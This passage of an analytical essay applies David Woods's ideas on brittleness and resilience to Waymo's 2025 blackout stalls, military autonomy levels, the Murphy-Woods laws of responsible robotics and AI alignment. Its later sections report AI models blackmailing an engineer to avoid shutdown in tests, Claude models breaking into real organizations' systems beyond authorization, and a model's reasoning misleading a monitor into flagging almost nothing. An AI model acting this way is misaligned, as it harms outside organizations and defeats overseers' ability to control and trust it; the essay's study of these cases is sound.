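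Cummings and Woods also mean different things by "brittleness." Cummings means a property of an algorithm that fails to recognize something, while Woods means a property of the whole operation, including the people and organizations behind the car. Her version has held up less well because the vision systems she criticized have improved a great deal, and his better fits what happened in San Francisco.

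### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of intersections. Yoshida reported in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of the cars stalled.

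Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), they got through 7,000 of them that day. But a car would occasionally send Waymo a request to confirm that its choice was the safest one. Briefly's *Waymo updates fleet in response to Bay Area outage chaos* reports that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars sat waiting for answers.

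This is saturation in Woods's sense, and it can happen without any change in how well each car drives. Queueing theory shows why it comes on so suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. In the simplest model, where requests arrive at random, the average time to get an answer is one minute divided by the difference between capacity and demand. At 10 requests a minute, a car waits six seconds on average. At 19, it waits a minute. At 30, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them needs another 15 minutes.

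The episode also fits Woods's description of getting stuck in an outdated approach. Waymo told Reuters that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and that it was now adapting it to its current scale (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the process had worked in smaller outages, which presumably gave the company little reason to revise it.

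People then improvised, and the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of stalled cars, according to messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit republished. Waymo suspended service, told cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in phases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) presented the outage as a source of lessons, and the company has since begun sending cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

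That update should make the fleet more robust to power cuts, which are now a known threat. The fleet may still not cope with an earthquake, when roads may be blocked and phone networks may fail along with the traffic lights. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Yoshida that San Francisco should hold a full-scale rehearsal. US airports must already run a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, and Koopman thinks a live drill is the only way to find out which assumptions the planners have missed. His proposal is a practical answer to Doyle's catch, though he did not put it in Woods's terms.

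### The construction closures

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

In *As AI enteres the real world*, Sullivan quotes a Road & Track report on an earlier recall of about 4,000 Waymo cars over similar failures. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. In May, cars in San Francisco drove between cones marking a closed lane seven times.

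Construction is not rare on highways, as Sullivan points out, so the closures are a weaker example of brittleness than the power cut. Any engineer would expect roadworks, so a car that drives into them lacks robustness. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars is closer to Norbert Wiener's literal-minded machine, because passing would have made sense if the patrol cars had merely been in the way. Calling both the closures and the power cut examples of brittleness would hide a practical difference. Waymo can address the closures with better training and testing on construction zones, but to prepare for the next citywide surprise it also needs spare capacity and arrangements with the city.

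### Safer on average, and failing together

These episodes have to be weighed against a very good safety record. A November 2026 Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A citywide failure would have to cause a great many injuries to cancel out that benefit.

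The record is compatible with what happened in the power cut because a stalled taxi doesn't count as an injury crash, even if it delays an ambulance. Averages also don't measure whether failures happen together. Koopman explains that human drivers react to trouble in different ways, whereas cars running the same software all react the same way, which produces what engineers call a common cause failure.

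Suppose a blackout gives each of 1,000 human drivers an independent 2% chance of getting stuck. About 20 will get stuck each time, and almost never more than 35. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars share one flaw that has a 0.4% chance of showing up in any given blackout and stops all of them when it does. On average, only four driverless cars get stuck per blackout, a fifth of the number for human drivers, but once in about 250 blackouts all 1,000 stop. A city that can plan for 20 stuck cars may have no plan for 1,000. Real fleets fall between these extremes, since Waymo's cars got through thousands of dark intersections on the same day that some of them stalled.

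Adding more miles does not settle the matter either. In 270 million miles, a fleet encounters many pedestrians and left turns but very few citywide blackouts, so there is still little evidence of how the cars handle blackouts. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites a 2016 paper that argued for other measures of safety besides side-by-side comparison with human drivers.

### What would count against the thesis

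Woods's general claim that every system has limits is hard to refute, because any failure fits it and any number of safe miles could mean only that the system has not reached its limits yet. For the same reason, the claim gives a regulator little to act on.

Some of his other claims are easier to test. He expects performance to collapse suddenly near saturation. If the number of stalled cars rose only in proportion to the size of the disruption, over many disruptions, that would contradict this. He also expects that reserves and help from neighbors determine who copes, which would be in doubt if fleets with few remote staff and no arrangements with the city recovered as quickly as well-prepared ones. The thesis would be seriously weakened if driverless fleets went through several large and unfamiliar emergencies, such as an earthquake or a flood, with less disruption than human drivers and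 no unusual effort by staff. The power cut illustrates saturation well, but it is a single case chosen after the fact and cannot settle any of these questions.

### Levels of autonomy in the military

Military planners have faced a similar problem, because they need to describe how much a machine can do by itself. Many used levels of autonomy, a scale from full human control to full machine control that goes back to Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s.

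In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define these levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, lists the roboticist Robin Murphy as first author. Bradshaw and colleagues quote the board's reasons at length. A mission consists of many functions that change over time and often run at once, and people and computers may divide each one differently. No single level describes a drone that might hold its altitude unaided, propose routes for an operator to approve, and leave the identification of targets entirely to people. The board also found that the levels made poor development milestones, and that attempts to define autonomy had wasted time and money on debates over terms. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) condensed the board's message to putting the mission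 first, not the platform.

Bradshaw, Woods and their coauthors built on the report in 2013. One of the seven myths they described is that autonomy is a single quantity. They split it into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. When the two do not match, people may over-trust a machine that has more freedom than competence or underuse one that has more competence than freedom. NASA underused the early Mars rovers, for example, managing them closely with a large team of engineers because a mistake would have been so costly.

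The other myth is that "autonomous systems" are autonomous. No machine or person is competent in every situation, so self-sufficiency always depends on the task and the setting. Even a Navy SEAL relies on a team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. A commander who hears that a system is autonomous may not think to ask which situations it can't handle.

Bradshaw and colleagues cite the board in support of their argument. That shows agreement between them, not that Woods influenced the board.

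### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University, describes two American air defense systems that can be roughly compared, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. They also have nearly the same modes. In one, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In another, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. The two would score about the same on a scale of autonomy.

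The Army and Navy used Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training relied more on rote drills than on judgment. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar contact, even when Aegis could do so itself, and its training manual warned them that parts of the system might malfunction.

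In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in its automatic mode, so a person confirmed the target it proposed. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

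The Navy's approach failed in a different way. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

These cases support the argument against levels of automation, since one evidently cannot tell from a system's mode how much judgment its operators exercise. They also fit Woods's view that brittleness belongs to the people and the machine together. The Patriot crews had prepared for fast missiles but encountered friendly aircraft, while the Vincennes crew was nearly overloaded and misread a correct display. Kahn and colleagues themselves explain the cases through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and treat the Vincennes as the reverse error. But a few disasters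 that happened 15 years apart and involved different threats cannot show which service had the better policy. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that neither approach removes the risk, and note that both systems have also served successfully for decades.

### Why regulators keep the levels

The idea of levels of autonomy has persisted despite this criticism. Even Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the idea, call it a central construct in human factors engineering. It persists partly because a scale can help in assigning duties even if it can't predict performance.

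The best-known example is the six-level scale of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2 the person is driving, even with hands and feet off the controls. At Level 3 the car drives but may ask the person to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 it never needs the person to take over. Regulators, insurers and buyers can all use these distinctions. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it described its Autosteer feature as SAE Level 2. This made clear that the driver remained responsible and that the fault to fix was the car's weak controls against misuse. A full account of how drivers and software share each function would be more accurate, but much harder to write into a recall notice or enforce.

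The danger is that people read too much into a level. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, so nobody has to sit behind the wheel. That label was still correct on the night of the power cut, but nobody could tell from it that the cars depended on a confirmation process that a citywide outage could overwhelm. Koopman and Cummings have proposed extra permits for robotaxi companies whose fleets grow past a certain size, so that they have to show they can handle large-scale failures. A regulator could keep the levels to establish who is driving, and use such permits to check how many cars can request help at once before requests go unanswered.

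## Responsible robotics and the alignment of AI models

The permits that Koopman and Cummings propose would place duties on companies that run driverless cars. Isaac Asimov's science fiction instead places duties on the robots, through three laws built into their brains. In 2009, Woods and the roboticist Robin Murphy argued in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that engineers had begun to take Asimov's laws too seriously, and proposed three alternatives. Their article is directly relevant to AI companies that now train models to follow written principles.

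### The laws of responsible robotics

Murphy described the article's origins in a blog post, CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009). Woods, annoyed by *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong, had texted her to drop everything and read it. She drafted the alternative laws one Saturday morning and insisted on three, to mirror Asimov's. She agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over.

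| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First law | A robot may not harm people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. | People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| Second law | A robot must obey people, unless that would break the first law. | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. |
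| Third law | A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the first two laws. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it also hands over control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws. |

The first alternative law applies to people and to the whole joint cognitive system. Murphy and Woods wanted developers to write a safety plan, fit robots with recorders like an aircraft's black box, and prepare for predictable problems such as a lost radio signal. They also suggested that developers consider what a panel of engineers would write about their professionalism after an accident.

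The second law replaces obedience with responsiveness. A robot might ignore a hacker, and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods explained the third law using the example of a robot near a ledge. The robot should not drive off the ledge unless a person needs it to, in which case control has to pass smoothly to that person.

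These laws are based on a distinction between two kinds of morality. Functional morality, as Murphy and Woods use the term, requires a robot to have enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions itself. Operational morality is the responsibility of the people who design, build, buy, deploy and handle the robot. They argued that Asimov's laws depend on robots having functional morality and leave out operational morality. After an accident, people treat the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. A moral agent must also be able to answer for its actions to others, who may reject its explanation and impose consequences, and robots did not take part in such exchanges.

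### What has changed since 2009

Murphy and Woods objected to Asimov's laws partly because of robots' limits at the time. They wrote that robots could not reliably recognize people or read their intentions, and could not hold an open-ended conversation. Murphy had heard a researcher tell the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's first law because it avoided people, but the robot was avoiding heat, including body heat. The Ohio State University article said people were still far from being able to teach robots a moral code.

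AI systems can now hold open-ended conversations, interpret complicated scenes and discuss ethics at length. Their perception still fails sometimes, but they can understand instructions, which removes one reason for rejecting functional morality.

The claim about responsibility does not depend on those weaknesses. If the law treats a robot as a product, its maker or owner is liable no matter how well it talks. Lawmakers could change that. In 2016, the European Parliament suggested recognizing robots as "electronic persons" and using Asimov's laws as guiding principles. Critics objected that fictional laws for robots could not protect humanity. According to *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (Hedlund and Persson, 2024), the suggestion did not reappear in the EU's later work on AI ethics.

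### Later laws and principles

Later lists of principles mostly agree with Murphy and Woods about who is responsible, though that alone doesn't show their influence. In 2010 a group convened by the EPSRC, a British research funder, drafted five principles of robotics, one of which is that humans are the responsible agents. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the drafters intended the first three to correct Asimov's laws. They could have decided those laws needed correcting without reading Murphy and Woods's 2009 article, since many roboticists were tired of them by then.

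Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists principles by date, with the Murphy-Woods laws second after Asimov's, and offers no critique of them. The list also includes a 2018 Microsoft guideline that chatbots should hand over seamlessly to a person when a conversation exceeds their competence. This is close to the third alternative law, but the similarity again doesn't prove influence. In Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), Andra Keay, who heads an industry association, recommends the 2009 article as an update of Asimov's laws, but says her own five laws most closely match the British principles.

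Hedlund and Persson build on Murphy and Woods's article by rewriting Asimov's laws as duties of AI developers. Because an algorithm that obeys everyone also obeys hackers, they use the article's idea of roles to limit the second law to obeying authorized people. Developers also cannot foresee everything a learning system will do, so it may seem unfair to hold them responsible for all of it. This problem has grown since 2009. In response, Hedlund and Persson discuss a proposal by other philosophers that developers supervise such a system much as a parent supervises a small child, and can be responsible for it without controlling every step.

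*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), a reply in the computing press, was more critical. According to its published summary, it argues that both Asimov's laws and the alternatives assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions are grounded in the interdependence of human and machine. The objection is odd, because Murphy and Woods had criticized Asimov for the same assumption, and it doesn't apply to their first law, which covers only people. It is stronger against their second law, because a robot that responds appropriately has to judge who someone is and what that person may ask of it. Murphy and Woods had noticed this themselves, and called it ironic that their human-centered laws required more capable robots. Interdependence had also been a theme of Woods's own work for decades.

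### Teaching a model why

Alignment researchers work on how an AI model itself behaves. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. A commentary in Lawfare interprets the constitution as an attempt to build a person with agency and a good character. That is a project in functional morality, in the terms of Murphy and Woods's 2009 paper "Beyond Asimov".

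*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how well several kinds of training work. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also included reasoning about ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. They then tried training on conversations much less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 85 million. In other experiments, training on documents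 about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model much safer than it was. Woods expects engineers to miss brittleness in this way. Training on the reasons for good behavior seems to carry over to new situations better than training on examples alone.

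Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of situations and that they cannot rule out others in which Claude would do serious harm. They experimented mostly on smaller models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack, which is to exploit flaws in how it is scored during training.

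This partly revives the case for functional morality. Training the model on advice about users' dilemmas changed how it acted in its own, which is hard to explain as memorized rules. Murphy and Woods gave no reason in 2009 to expect that. But the experiments measure conduct, and a model that behaves well is still not responsible for its actions in the sense they meant. People also wrote the constitution, chose the training data and decided when the results were good enough to release the model. If the model's conduct depends on those decisions, its makers bear more responsibility for it.

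### Two meanings of misalignment

Woods's group at Ohio State calls a machine misaligned when its model of the situation does not fit the world. The standard case is Wiener's literal-minded machine, which cannot detect that its model is wrong. Alignment researchers use the term for a machine whose goals do not fit what people intend. Better information should correct a wrong model, but it may only help a machine with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

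A series of incidents in 2026 makes it possible to compare the two meanings. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a long assessment of the models' behavior. The assessment does not use Woods's concepts, so applying them here tests his ideas but is not evidence of his influence.

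The models discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, which led Anthropic to change its view of the incidents by September. It had initially called them closer to operational failures. That view was similar to a first impression of the models as literal-minded machines, which had a false picture of their situation and took actions that would have been acceptable in the simulation described to them.

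Its researchers reran the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made little difference to the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. This suggests that its false picture of the situation was not the whole problem. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the same model, which saw the same evidence but not the work leading up to it, were much more likely to recognize it as real. Unlike Wiener's machine, Mythos 5 could often recognize the mismatch between its picture and reality, but it was worse at this in the middle of a task.

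The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. Its mistake was therefore closer to the Ohio State meaning, though it had barely tried to check its assumption. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet and stopped once it realized it was not. It carried on in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

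Anthropic describes the common faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning does not fit neatly under either meaning, since the drive to finish a task seems to have distorted the model's picture of the world. Woods has studied something similar in people, such as NASA staff before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His account of automation accounts for this less easily, because it describes machines that cannot tell whether their picture of the world is correct.

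The incidents also support the idea of operational morality. Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the instructions did not state which systems were off limits. In the fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic found in August, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A test environment that gives a model no way to hand back a task violates the third alternative law, whatever the model's values. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been properly isolated.

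Human decisions had also shaped the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other was trained without those exercises and penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable, but now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

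### Safety engineers and alignment researchers

Some safety engineers think that alignment researchers focus on the model and neglect the organization around it. They want to know who can halt a deployment and who listens to dissent when a company is eager to launch. They ask companies for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They often cite Nancy Leveson of MIT, who treats safety as a property of the whole system, not of its parts.

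This criticism only partly fits Anthropic's assessment, which tests several monitoring systems and announces an independent inquiry by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic also set new requirements for outside testing partners. Even so, most of the assessment concerns the model's reasoning and training, with much less analysis of the misconfiguration that exposed real organizations.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave a different answer in February 2026. He had worked at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere. These had to work the first time, in places where nobody could fully test them. His colleagues succeeded because they knew exactly what each part was supposed to do and understood the parts well enough to predict how they would behave in new conditions. They also checked those predictions against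 many safe tests to find what they had overlooked.

Byrnes argues that nobody has this understanding of advanced AI. An engineer can specify a sensor's reading, timing and permitted error, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because the AI's value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. Even Jeff Bezos could not have specified in 1994 how Amazon should run a cloud computing business. Byrnes also argues that a list of prohibitions doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody knows how to engineer "don't break the law" to that standard either.

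He accepts the engineers' methods and calls them the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time. His argument is strong against safety engineering that begins with a complete specification, but weaker against Woods, who assumes that specifications are incomplete. Murphy and Woods wrote in 2009 that disturbances are virtually guaranteed even when nobody can predict their details, and that designers should prepare for them. For example, a company can build an independent way to cut a data center's power without understanding how the model inside it reasons.

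Preparing to recover makes sense only if people survive the first failure with enough control to respond. Woods's approach suits failures like Anthropic's incidents, after which the company could notify the victims, change its tests and retrain its models. It offers no ready solution if, as Byrnes fears, advanced AI systems get a chance to entrench their power irreversibly.

### Machines that mislead their supervisors

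Another objection is that none of Woods's classic cases involves a machine that deceives or outthinks the people in charge. MCAS, for example, did not try to get around its pilots. People who apply Leveson's methods to AI acknowledge the difference. A capable AI could tamper with the logs its overseers read, or influence the institutions meant to control it, which would give its overseers a security problem as well as a safety problem.

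Observability is less useful if the machine produces the information that its supervisors see. Mythos 5 is a mild example, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. When researchers gave an AI monitor the transcript of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When they removed the reasoning, the monitor had less information but flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Woods's advice to make automation observable should therefore be extended for models like this one, so that supervisors can see what a machine does separately from its own account of why.

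### Alignment as a human problem

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have moved closer to Woods's starting point. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that developers depend on human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing a model and overseeing its work. They identify five weaknesses in that supervision:

- biased judgments that vary with context
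- values on which people disagree
- limited attention
- difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to check advanced work

Researchers who rely on a preference model's scores to select training examples can pass its weaknesses in judgment on to the next model. *Teaching Claude Why* contains a possible example. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model they used to score answers during training, and got worse results than with a simpler filter. They think the preference model, much like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in the dilemmas involved.

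Woods would recognize the limits on attention and expertise from control rooms and cockpits. He would respond by changing what the machine shows people and how they share the work with it. Voudouris and colleagues want to amplify human judgments so that they remain reliable training signals when AI systems exceed unaided human expertise. These aims are compatible, and an overseer with better displays may well give better training signals.

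Few alignment researchers seem to cite Woods. Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor Anthropic's September assessment relies on his work, and Byrnes discusses high-reliability engineering without citing him. People who bring safety engineering into alignment tend to draw on Leveson instead. A handful of documents is too few to judge the whole field, but these give no reason to think that Woods has influenced how companies train their models. The clearest use of the 2009 laws is still in Hedlund and Persson's chapter on engineering ethics.
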